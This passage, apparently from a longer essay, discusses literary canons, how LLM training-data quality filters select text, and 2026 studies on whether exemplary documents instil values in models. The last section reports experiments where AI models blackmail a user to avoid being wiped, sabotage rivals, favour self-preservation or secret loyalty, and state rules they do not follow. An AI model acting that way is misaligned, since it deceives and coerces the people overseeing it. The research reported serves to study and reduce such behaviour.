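Music Lab's counts recorded what ordinary listeners chose, whereas most of the lists in the textual studies record what experts approved. Porter measured popularity and prestige separately for 1,406 authors. For popularity he used the number of ratings an author has on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, and for prestige the number of scholarly articles about the author in the MLA International Bibliography. George R. R. Martin has many ratings but very few articles, while the medieval poet John Gower has many articles but very few ratings. Shakespeare has many of both, with some 38,000 articles, almost four times as many as Joyce, who has the second most. On a linear scale, perhaps forty authors are clearly separated from the rest.

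Porter describes two ways writers reach the top of the canon and credits Guillory with comparing them to an aeroplane and a rocket. Austen and Dickens took the aeroplane's route, in which the British public read them in large numbers and critics eventually confirmed the public's choice. Herman Melville's rise was the rocket's. *Moby-Dick* never sold out its first printing of 3,000 copies, and twentieth-century critics made him famous long after his death, with little help from the public.

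Zora Neale Hurston's rise was faster still. Before 1970, only four articles in the bibliography were mainly about her, all her novels were out of print, and none had sold more than 5,000 copies. Then scholars and writers, especially the novelist Alice Walker, championed her work. The bibliography now has over 700 articles about her, and she has more ratings on Goodreads than Milton. Her novels had not changed, so at least one generation of critics badly misjudged them. Either those of the 1960s overlooked a great writer or later ones promoted a lesser one.

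Critics and the public often don't judge independently. Porter thinks many of Hurston's readers first read her in a classroom, and concludes that "people read what we study". Her Goodreads ratings therefore partly reflect her standing with scholars. Dickens's early sales are better evidence of merit, because no teacher required people to buy his books.

### A stable core and a shifting edge

To see how prestige changes, Porter took the twenty authors with the most articles about them today and ranked them decade by decade from the 1940s. Several changed places, with Joyce and Samuel Beckett among those who climbed. The chart understates the turnover because Porter chose the twenty by their present standing, so an author who ranked high in 1945 and has since dropped out can't appear. His counts are also cumulative, so articles written eighty years ago still count toward an author's rank.

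Popularity fades much faster. Porter looked up who wrote the ten bestselling books in the United States in 1918. None of these writers now has more than the median prestige for his 1,406 authors, and readers and scholars have almost entirely forgotten four of them. Stephen McKenna's *Sonia* was in that top ten, and a century later McKenna had 45 ratings and one article. Prestige can fade too. Walter Scott dominated the early nineteenth century with both critics and the public, but he now ranks below Mary Wollstonecraft in prestige and below James Fenimore Cooper in popularity.

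Encyclopaedia Britannica published its *Great Books of the Western World* in 1952, with 74 authors, all of them men. The second edition, in 1990, had 130. It kept 70 of the original authors, including Homer, Plato, Dante and Shakespeare, and dropped four: the Greek geometer Apollonius, the physicist Joseph Fourier, and the novelists Henry Fielding and Laurence Sterne. The additions included Molière, Voltaire, Nietzsche and the set's first four women, Jane Austen, George Eliot, Willa Cather and Virginia Woolf.

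So about 95 per cent of the old list survived, but newcomers made up nearly half of the new one. The survival rate probably overstates how stable the canon is, because the same publisher and much the same editors made both lists, and they could add authors without removing many. Readers and scholars can't do that as easily, because their time and attention are limited. Still, the general pattern agrees with Porter's. A small central group of authors hardly changes, while a much larger group around it depends on who is choosing and when.

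Age alone doesn't explain which authors are at the centre of the canon. If fame accumulated at a steady rate, the oldest authors would have the most. In Porter's data, nineteenth-century authors have the highest median prestige, followed by those from the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, and seventeenth-century authors rank below twentieth-century ones.

Shakespeare and Homer are safe choices when weighting a training corpus, on almost any theory of canons, but it is risky to treat the rest of the ranking as equally firm. A corpus weighted by reputation in 1900 would have included a lot of Scott and very little Melville or John Donne.

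### Telling merit from a head start

Defenders of the canon can fairly say that it isn't arbitrary. The best songs in Music Lab seldom failed, canonical prose differs measurably from other prose, and reviewers of poetry wanted much the same things for a century. Critics can answer that an institution with fixed tastes would produce the same patterns in the texts, and that Music Lab produced large differences in success from the order of events alone. The critics have the stronger case for the middle of any ranking, where chance reordered the songs most. At the very top, I think the defenders are probably right that merit matters a good deal, although neither side has shown this for books.

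One way to test whether canons track merit is to hide the writers' names. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the Cambridge critic I. A. Richards described giving students poems without saying who wrote them. Many of them dismissed Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins and admired verse that hardly anyone now reads. This suggests that readers rely heavily on reputation, but Richards blamed poor training, and Hume would have agreed. If only practised readers can judge merit, hiding the names can't settle the question, because practised readers recognise the poems.

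Another way is to change how often people encounter a work. The psychologist James Cutting reported in 2003 that students tended to prefer the Impressionist paintings that books had reproduced most often. After he repeatedly showed a class the less-reproduced paintings during a term, the preference disappeared. This looks much like Smith's account of how classics shape the tastes of the people who come to admire them.

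In "Mere Exposure to Bad Art" (2013), Aaron Meskin and colleagues later tested this by repeatedly showing students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, who sold vast numbers of pictures of glowing cottages, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students saw a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their liking for the Millais paintings did not fall in the same way. This was one small study, and the researchers themselves chose Kinkade as the bad painter, but it supports Bloom's idea that good work is work people can return to.

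A proper test for novels would combine these methods. Researchers could pair canonical novels with forgotten ones of the same year and genre, and recruit experienced readers in several countries who had never heard of either. Each person would be randomly assigned one novel from a pair to reread and discuss over several months. Language models would be poor substitutes for these readers because they have been trained on the reviews. If the forgotten novels did just as well after equal attention, Smith would be right about most of the canon. If the canonical novels did better in country after country, their long survival would be good evidence of merit.

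## What automatic quality filters select

There is too much raw text in a training corpus for experienced readers to judge it all. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages for its first model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), and a person reading one every minute would need more than 450,000 years to finish. Developers therefore leave nearly all of the judging to quality filters, and since 2019 they have changed their minds several times about what the filters should look for.

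### From Reddit votes to school marks

OpenAI trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on an earlier version of WebText2, the collection of web pages chosen by Reddit votes. Reddit users voted for links, which people might share because they were funny or shocking. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined a public imitation of this collection because OpenAI had not released the original. One per cent of the websites supplied 75 per cent of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top of the list. In 2016 most Reddit users were men, most were under thirty, and more than twice as many called themselves liberal as conservative.

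GPT-3's filter used such pages, along with books and Wikipedia, as its reference set, so it extended the earlier judgements to pages nobody had voted on. The books were probably not much of a literary canon. OpenAI did not say where they came from, but Gururangan and colleagues found that L. Ron Hubbard and Danielle Steel were among the most common authors in Books3, a large and apparently pirated collection that other developers used.

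In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected for educational value. Its makers used Llama 3, a large model from Meta, to score a sample of pages out of five. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores, because running the large one over the whole web would have cost too much. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the scoring instructions, which rate how useful a page would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school". A page gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic and a second for addressing education more directly, even in a disorganised way. It gets a third if it coherently introduces ideas from the school curriculum, and a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter for children. The fifth is for outstanding teaching material without any "non-educational or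 complex content", which, read literally, rules out full marks for both *Middlemarch* and a graduate textbook on quantum mechanics. Developers usually keep pages that score at least 3.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), usually shortened to DCLM, returned to measuring likeness but changed the reference set. It trained a filter to tell 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 ordinary web pages. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), some of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, an artificial collection of requests and answers meant for training assistants. The others were the answers with the most votes on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. None came from Wikipedia or books. Reddit users were again helping to define quality, this time by voting on answers instead of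 links.

With each change, "quality" came to mean something more practical. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, "not intrinsic document quality". Developers mostly measure usefulness with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

Wikipedia has lost much of its privileged position as a result. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI describes how it set the proportions of its corpus by training many small models on different mixtures and comparing their results. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks made up 0.04 per cent of the training text, and the model went through them about 0.7 times. For GPT-3, Wikipedia made up 3 per cent of the training text, and the model went through it 3.4 times. The enormous growth of corpora since 2020 explains most of the fall in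 Wikipedia's share, but does not by itself explain why a developer would stop repeating it.

### What developers use now

The 2024 definitions are still in use. Olmo 3's filter selected pages resembling DCLM's two sources and two collections of chatbot conversations. The team sorted the web into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, dropped the bottom 40 per cent and repeated the best text up to seven times. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents the training of a small open model, uses DCLM's selection and FineWeb-Edu pages scoring at least 3.

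Reflection tested both filters in 2026 and was dissatisfied with them. Its team hand-picked a small set of pages that were clearly good or clearly bad, and measured how often each filter scored a good page above a bad one. DCLM's filter did so 65 per cent of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52 per cent, where chance would give 50. The team had deliberately chosen awkward cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. But on an ordinary sample of web pages, where a language model judged which were worth keeping, DCLM's filter still scored only about 60 per cent and FineWeb-Edu's 66.

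The company then built its own filter much as FineWeb-Edu was built, but with a different criterion. A strong language model followed handwritten instructions to label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and a small classifier learned to imitate those labels. On the hand-picked pages, the classifier ranked the good one higher 91 per cent of the time. A model trained on DCLM's ranking would have needed about 1.35 times as much computation to predict general web text as well as a model trained on the new filter's ranking.

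Reflection also tested how selective to be. The team divided the English web into twenty tiers of equal size and trained models on only the best few. The smallest models did best when trained on the top three tiers, and the largest tested did best with the top six. Since the final model would be larger still and train for longer, the team kept nine tiers, or 45 per cent of the text, and repeated the best of it about twice. For a corpus of this size, a wide selection with extra weight on the best text seems to work better than a narrow one.

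Few developers explain their methods this fully. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked what 27 releases of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, disclosed about pretraining. Twenty-three gave the size of the corpus, but only five adequately explained how the developers acquired it, and none adequately described its mix of subjects. The published filters are therefore a good guide to the methods available in 2026, but not to how often the largest companies use each one.

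### How a classifier filter works

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a filter based on likeness. A developer takes equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the general web. A program turns each document into a few hundred numbers that reflect its subject and wording, and the classifier learns how to weight these numbers to tell the two groups apart. It then gives every web page a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the page is to have come from the reference set. The developer keeps a fixed share of pages with the highest scores, such as the top tenth.

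If the classifier were perfect, it would give a document x the score

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)).

Here p_HQ(x) is the probability of drawing a document like x from the reference set, and p_LQ(x) is the probability of drawing one from the general web. HQ and LQ stand for "high quality" and "low quality", but they are only labels for the two groups. The formula follows because the two groups contribute equal numbers of examples, so the chance that a document came from the reference set depends only on how common such documents are in each group.

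Suppose the reference set is Wikipedia, and the filter scores a footballer's biography and an article about mosses. Biographies like this one have a probability of 0.010 in Wikipedia and 0.010 on the web, so the score is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.010), or 0.5. Articles like the one on mosses have a probability of 0.004 in Wikipedia and 0.001 on the web, so the score is 0.004/(0.004 + 0.001), or 0.8. (Real documents have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The article on mosses ranks higher because, although such biographies are two and a half times as common in Wikipedia as articles like it, they are ten times as common on the web.

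This may explain why filters like DCLM's can give respectable news articles scores close to zero. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that news is common on the web but rare in a reference set made of questions and answers. For a news article, the formula therefore divides a small number by a large one, however well the article is written.

### Removing the ordinary

*The Data-Quality Illusion*, the October 2025 version of a paper by Nait Saada and colleagues, challenges many developers' assumption that a filter finds the web pages closest to its reference set. The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' results on a test of school science. If it had also brought the training text closer to the reference set, the models should have become better at predicting that set. With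 most reference sets, they improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two of them, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

To find out why, the team divided one reference set into tenths by the filter's scores. As filtering became stricter, models kept improving on the highest-scoring tenth but became much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth, which was more like ordinary web pages. In effect, the filter was also rejecting part of the set that was supposed to define quality.

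Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering is useful mainly for "removing bad data at scale", and much less for finding a small selection of the best texts. Like taste in Bourdieu's account, filtering works largely by rejection. But the formula measures only how common a kind of text is, not how bad it is. It works because so much of the common text on the web is spam, boilerplate and advertising, but it also penalises good writing of a common kind.

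In one of their experiments, a model trained on filtered web text outscored one trained on the reference set used to filter it. They first picked out the fifth of the web that most resembled OpenOrca, a collection of model-written answers. They then used this selection as a new reference set to filter the web again, keeping only the top 1 per cent. A model trained on the final selection scored 53.8 per cent, against 50.1 for one trained on the new reference set. That reference set was also web text chosen by a machine, which makes the result less surprising. The study had no equally large library of good books, so it doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat one.

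Their other test gives stronger evidence against the idea that the scores measure quality. If one text is better than another, training on it should often help a model predict the worse one too. The team confirmed this with text they had damaged by shuffling the words in some documents. With a few exceptions, models trained on less damaged text did better on badly damaged text than models trained on the badly damaged text itself. Pages ranked by a filter's scores did not follow this pattern. Models trained on pages with middling scores were better at predicting the top 5 per cent than models trained on the top 5 per cent, possibly because the middling pages were more varied.

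Real classifiers also use shortcuts that the formula leaves out. The documents in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web pages, so a filter trained on it learned to give short pages higher scores. The bias persisted when the team removed the shorter documents from the reference set, and disappeared only when they chose shorter web pages for comparison.

### Whose writing gets through

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether a filter that measures how closely text resembles edited prose favours writers from privileged places. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description, and their version distinguished reference texts from ordinary web pages with about 92 per cent accuracy. They then applied it to 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because pupils everywhere write about similar things,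 and official statistics describe the places where they live.

Articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools, or from places with more expensive homes, more university graduates and a more urban population. Each effect was modest when the team held the others constant. Average scores rose by one percentage point if home values doubled, if the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 points, or if the urban share of the population rose by 14 points. But these advantages tend to go together. On the team's estimates, articles from a school in a wholly urban county, where homes nearby cost $800,000 and 60 per cent of adults have degrees, would score about 13 points higher on average than articles from a school of the same size in a wholly rural county, where homes cost $100,000 and 10 per cent have degrees.

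Even so, all the factors together accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private ones when the other factors were equal, which a simple explanation based on privilege would not predict.

Subject mattered much more. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling the length raised it by 9, the opposite of the OpenOrca filter's bias. The comparison of schools didn't control for subject, so part of the gap between town and country may come from what pupils chose to write about. Even so, a rural pupil's account of the county fair would still be less likely to reach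 a model.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other ideas of good writing. The filter's scores did not differ significantly between about 9,900 articles from news sources that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from sources they rated as unreliable. For 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question affected the scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, probably because students answered the travel question with personal stories.

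The filter gave high scores to non-fiction and long novels that had won a Pulitzer Prize, but it gave low scores to prize-winning poetry and plays, which ranked below amateur fan fiction. Some of this is understandable, since a play looks very unlike an encyclopedia article. But a filter that can't recognise good verse would probably discard a web page of Donne's poems along with pages of advertisements. Another common kind of filter drops pages that a small language model predicts poorly. This might well count against canonical novels too, since models predict them less accurately than other fiction.

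The study used a copy of GPT-3's filter, and developers have mostly moved on from GPT-3's definition of quality. It is still good evidence about filters that score text by its similarity to edited prose, because the team could compare the scores with facts about the writers' surroundings. DCLM's filter might score informal writing higher, since its reference set includes Reddit answers, but that needs testing.

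### A notable cup of tea

FineWeb-Edu's instructions are to judge educational value, so in principle a plain page full of information should score higher than a polished page with none. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz checked whether polish alone could raise the score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The model had to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing and stay within about 10 per cent of the original length.

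| Filter | Average score before rewriting | Rise | Average score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 0.30 | 1.49 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 0.43 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 0.41 | 1.59 |

The two NemoCurator filters, from the chip company Nvidia, use the same general method as FineWeb-Edu's. Scores rose for all three filters, and with FineWeb-Edu's the rewritten pages scored higher in all 26 subject areas tested. An average rise of 0.3 is small, but it can lift a page over a filter's cut-off. With FineWeb-Edu's filter, about 6 per cent of the rewritten pages reached the cut-off of 3 after scoring 2 or less in their original form.

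In one of the pages, a customer praised a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version is headed "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and calls the customer "the user". The rewrite raised the page's score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, the usual pass mark. A blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku went from slightly below zero to 1.79, with the poem unchanged. By contrast, a lesson plan about binary code, which really was educational, scored 4.17 before rewriting and 4.15 afterwards.

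Some of the increase may be deserved. The instructions expressly reward coherence and clear organisation, and a disorganised page may well teach a model more after someone has tidied it. This could justify a small rise, but hardly the increase for the tea page. A reader learns no more about tea from the rewritten version, and loses the customer's voice.

The large model whose scores the filter imitates is probably partly at fault. Master's students scored 100 documents, three to a document, using the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages. They also warn that someone could get propaganda into a corpus by making it look like an encyclopedia article.

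Some developers now do this kind of rewriting on purpose. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model small enough to run on a phone, reports using a model to rephrase pages that fell just short of a high educational score. If the German model learns more from the new versions, this is a sensible way to use material that a filter would otherwise discard. The harbour pilot's essay about tides might then reach a model, though the rewrite would probably lose the pilot's voice.

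### What the filters gain, and for whom

Developers keep using these filters because models trained on filtered text do better on benchmarks. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026), Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues note that developers who trained on FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's selections could match a model trained on less selective text with as little as a tenth as much text. They report extending both filters to more than a hundred languages. They had a model translate about five million foreign documents into English, scored the translations with the English filters, and trained a small classifier to predict those scores from the original texts.

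The table gives results for two one-billion-parameter models trained on English and twenty other languages. One was trained on text filtered only by simple rules against spam and duplicates, and the other on the 10% of the text that the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter scored highest.

| Benchmark | Simple rules only (%) | FineWeb-Edu filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School science, in English (ARC) | 38.8 | 49.0 |
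| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| General knowledge, many languages (Global-MMLU) | 27.4 | 29.9 |
| Regional knowledge (INCLUDE) | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Finishing a description of an everyday scene (HellaSwag) | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Average of all nine benchmarks | 38.5 | 41.4 |

Scores rose by far the most in school science, as one would expect from a filter that selects school lessons, and barely rose for everyday scenes. In a model with eight billion parameters, the average rose only from 52.9 to 53.2 per cent, or to 53.4 with the adapted DCLM filter. That is a weaker test of filtering, though, because the team changed only the last 63 billion tokens of training, after the model had processed 9.5 trillion.

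*Organize the Web* (2025) examines where such gains come from by sorting web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and news articles. Copying only FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats, without using its filter to choose individual pages, kept up to 84 per cent of the improvement. Those proportions also resembled the ones that work best for MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam questions. So a good deal of what FineWeb-Edu's filter measures is subject matter and format that happen to suit exams. The same method worked much less well for DCLM's filter, which must measure something else about the pages.

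In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this bias towards exams. They trained a filter on a model's ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, and used it to build French and English models. Their eight-billion-parameter model averaged 68 per cent on English benchmarks, ten points behind OLMo 2, a comparable open model. But a judge model often preferred its writing, including its continuations of scientific abstracts.

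This suggests that benchmarks miss something about prose, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The judge was a version of Llama closely related to the one that supplied the quality ratings, so both may have favored the same kind of writing. The filter also may not have caused the low benchmark results. In a smaller comparison, the team's most selective English collection and FineWeb-Edu were the two best of four. Gaperon differed from OLMo 2 in other ways, such as the amount of French in its training.

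Godey and colleagues also found that common filters give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. A strict filter may therefore raise the proportion of test questions in a corpus, and some of the apparent improvement could come from models having seen the answers.

The filters do more than teach models to pass tests. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) examined the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples for each of its filters. The highest-scoring pages were informative and well organised, while the lowest-scoring ones were badly written or empty. Good pages of an unusual or very common kind fall between those extremes and are harder to judge.

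Sabolčec and colleagues asked whether applying an English standard to other languages added a cultural bias, and concluded that it did not. They compared the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter with one built directly from multilingual examples. On questions about regional knowledge in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese, small models averaged 36.0 per cent when trained with the adapted filter and 35.3 per cent with the multilingual one. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about customs around the world, larger models scored 61.6 and 61.4 respectively. With a version of the filter that had learned only from English examples, the score was slightly lower, at 59.3.

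They say their conclusion holds only if the original English filter is unbiased. These tests also compare one filter with another, not with unfiltered text. (The broader comparison, which included less filtered text, found a small gain in regional knowledge.) The results for single countries are too imprecise to show much. On CulturalBench the adapted filter did worse for France, with 57.1 per cent against 64.3, but the gap could be a single answer, since 8 and 9 right answers out of 14 would give those figures.

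The study also differs from the one about school newspapers because its benchmarks test whether a model can answer questions about a place, while Gururangan and colleagues looked at whose writing gets through a filter. A model could learn about Brazilian funeral customs from an encyclopedia and answer every question correctly, even if the filter had removed every page in which a Brazilian described a funeral.

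## Whether exemplary texts pass on values

George Steiner's camp officer knew Goethe well and behaved monstrously, and a model could likewise pass any exam in moral philosophy without acting on the answers it gave. In 2026 several groups trained copies of the same model on different texts to test whether texts about good conduct make a model behave well. Few of these texts were literature, and most were about AI models and written to order by AI models.

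### Stories about well-behaved machines

When a text introduces an AI assistant, a model that has only been pretrained has to predict what such an assistant would do next. Its training data includes text about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and many research papers about AI systems that deceive people. Some researchers suspect that writing about *misalignment*, which is conduct that goes against what a system's developers intended, helps to cause it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion in *Alignment Pretraining*.

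The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human characters, which made up 9 per cent of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which other models had written for the purpose. These included research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film plots. In one set, AIs gave in to temptation, while in the other they resisted and the documents explained why.

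The test consists of 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, a model designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding being shut down. The score is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad option, averaged over eight ways of laying out the question, with the answers in both orders.

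The team produced synthetic documents for 2,671 of the questions, about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, and none for the other 1,503.

| What the model read | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
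| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The results in the right-hand column suggest that the models hadn't merely memorised the right answers. They aren't conclusive, because Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and the good options may share a tone that a model could learn from the documents.

A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary text was not far from that, so it may have had no settled preference. The fall to 9 per cent is therefore better evidence that a model acquired a consistent habit than that it lost a bad one. The test is also rather easy, because it presents two courses of action and makes the difference between them plain. A model that picks the honest option here might still cheat halfway through a long job, when nothing marks the choice as a moral one.

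Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary reading. Oddly, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs now did better than the one with ordinary reading. The team suggests that training can correct bad behaviour more easily in a model that has read plenty of it, which is also the explanation that emerged from the experiment with 4chan posts.

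Adding the documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of the process, gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most four points. Tice and colleagues have good evidence that a small share of exemplary text can change which actions a model prefers, and that ordinary post-training does not erase the change.

### Conduct and reasons

Anthropic's researchers used a test in which the model has to act. In one scenario, a model that handles an organisation's email learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail in situations like this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers tried to stop Claude from doing so.

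Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude resisted temptations similar to those in tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of bad behaviour on these tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then told the model to think hard about its ethical position while producing new transcripts, and deleted this instruction before training. Claude resists temptation in both sets, but in the new one it usually explains why. Training on the new set brought the rate down to about 3 per cent.

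The most likely explanation is that an example of conduct without reasons is consistent with too many lessons. In one of the plain transcripts, an email gives an AI that assesses damaged propellers the chance to sabotage a rival system. Before declining, the AI lists the urgent repair, the rival's poor safety record and its own goals. A model trained on this might learn that sabotage is wrong, that repairs come first, or just that it should ignore such emails. In a transcript with reasons, the AI refuses to alter performance data because doing so would falsify records and it opposes deception. These reasons leave far fewer lessons to draw, and those lessons also apply to other situations.

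Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, so this explanation is an interpretation. They ruled out one rival explanation, the quantity of text, by repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set.

Three million tokens of text in which nobody tempts the AI worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the team's best transcripts, in which the AI resists temptation. In the smaller set, a person asks for advice about a difficult case, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work, and the model gives a considered reply. The last step in making each reply mattered most. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the reply to fit. When the team skipped this step, the rate of bad behaviour was nineteen times as high, at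 19 per cent. This is strong evidence for choosing texts carefully, although quality here meant agreement with one company's document.

In a further experiment, the team trained a model on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, and then on a general set of conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories numbered about 12,000 and were together roughly as long as 225 novels. None was specifically about blackmail, and many involved only minor difficulties, such as an awkward conversation. The narrator describes the AI's thoughts as it sets a boundary or deals with self-criticism, so a model learns the motive along with the action. Adding the stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

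This is the closest AI research has come to the old claim that fiction improves people, and it is good evidence that fiction can change what a model does. But Anthropic had a model write these stories to teach a lesson it had already chosen, so they resemble the hymns of Isaac Watts, which Arnold thought less improving than Shakespeare. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the psychological detail helped or whether any stories about kind AIs would have done as well. The model also still resorts to blackmail nearly one time in five, so it has not learned the lesson very thoroughly, though the researchers expect more text to lower the rate further.

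The values a model learns seem to be tied partly to a character, so the model may drop them when it is given another name. In a test that involved sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

### Two per cent of contrary examples

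Post-training examples often fit more than one motive. A model that declines to overcharge a customer might be honest, or it might be afraid of being caught. Chloe Li and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). They found that training a model on documents about its spec, the developer's written account of how it should behave, can influence what it later learns from ambiguous examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues confirmed that this works in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), then looked for conditions under which it stops working.

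They invented a sea-trading region where an AI clerk assigns voyages to crews. Under the Qalvori Charter, each voyage goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year, regardless of cost, with further rules for ties. A clerk who cares only about money picks the cheapest crew. The team trained a large open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. The model then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with either motive.

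When the fair crew and the cheapest crew were different, this model chose the fair one 90 per cent of the time. A model that had read about profit-seeking clerks, and learned from the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Up to this point, the reading had the effect its supporters hope for. The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the fair one. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13 per cent of the time. The profit-seeking model was nearly as easy to change, as 2 per cent of contrary examples cut its rate from 92 to 46 per cent.

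In conversation, the model that no longer followed the charter was hard to tell from the one that did. Both could state the rules, and they expressed a preference for rules over profit about equally often, so a developer who tested their values by interview would have noticed nothing wrong. In a related experiment, where models learned the job by trial and reward, one model quoted phrases from the charter while working out its answer, then picked the cheapest crew.

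Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model applies principles it has only read about. They taught the job with examples that all followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53 per cent of the time when it had read about them, and 19 per cent when it had not. For Gemma 3, a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. These gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone obeying them. A second invented setting was a programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons. In that setting, models became less likely to follow the rules missing from their examples as training went on.

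These results come mostly from single training runs, and the charter's rules are arbitrary. The only training texts that support the Qalvori Charter are the team's own documents, whereas arguments against blackmail appear in novels, newspapers, law reports and sermons. Values with such wide support may well hold up better than an invented rule about crews. If they do, that is partly because of the broad corpus rather than the exemplary documents.

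Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of their documents survived further training by reward, and that behaviour kept improving. The two findings are compatible, because the later training in their experiment aimed at harmlessness and so agreed with the documents, while the 164 examples contradicted them. The effect of reading about good conduct seems to last as long as later training doesn't reward the opposite. This condition is awkward for commercial developers, who also reward models for finishing tasks and pleasing customers.

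Other work supports this. According to Baines and colleagues, Tomek Korbak and others at OpenAI found that the effects of such midtraining tended to disappear once a model had learned to reason at length, with no clear improvement in realistic tests. Baines and colleagues also cite Desiree Cho and colleagues, who found that midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when a model had to resist active pressure. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that among models that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining, those later trained on general helpful answers showed less of it than those later trained on computer code, in every language tested. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained Claude directly on temptations like those in their tests. It behaved better on the tests, but no better in separate automated audits.

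### One text and its commentary

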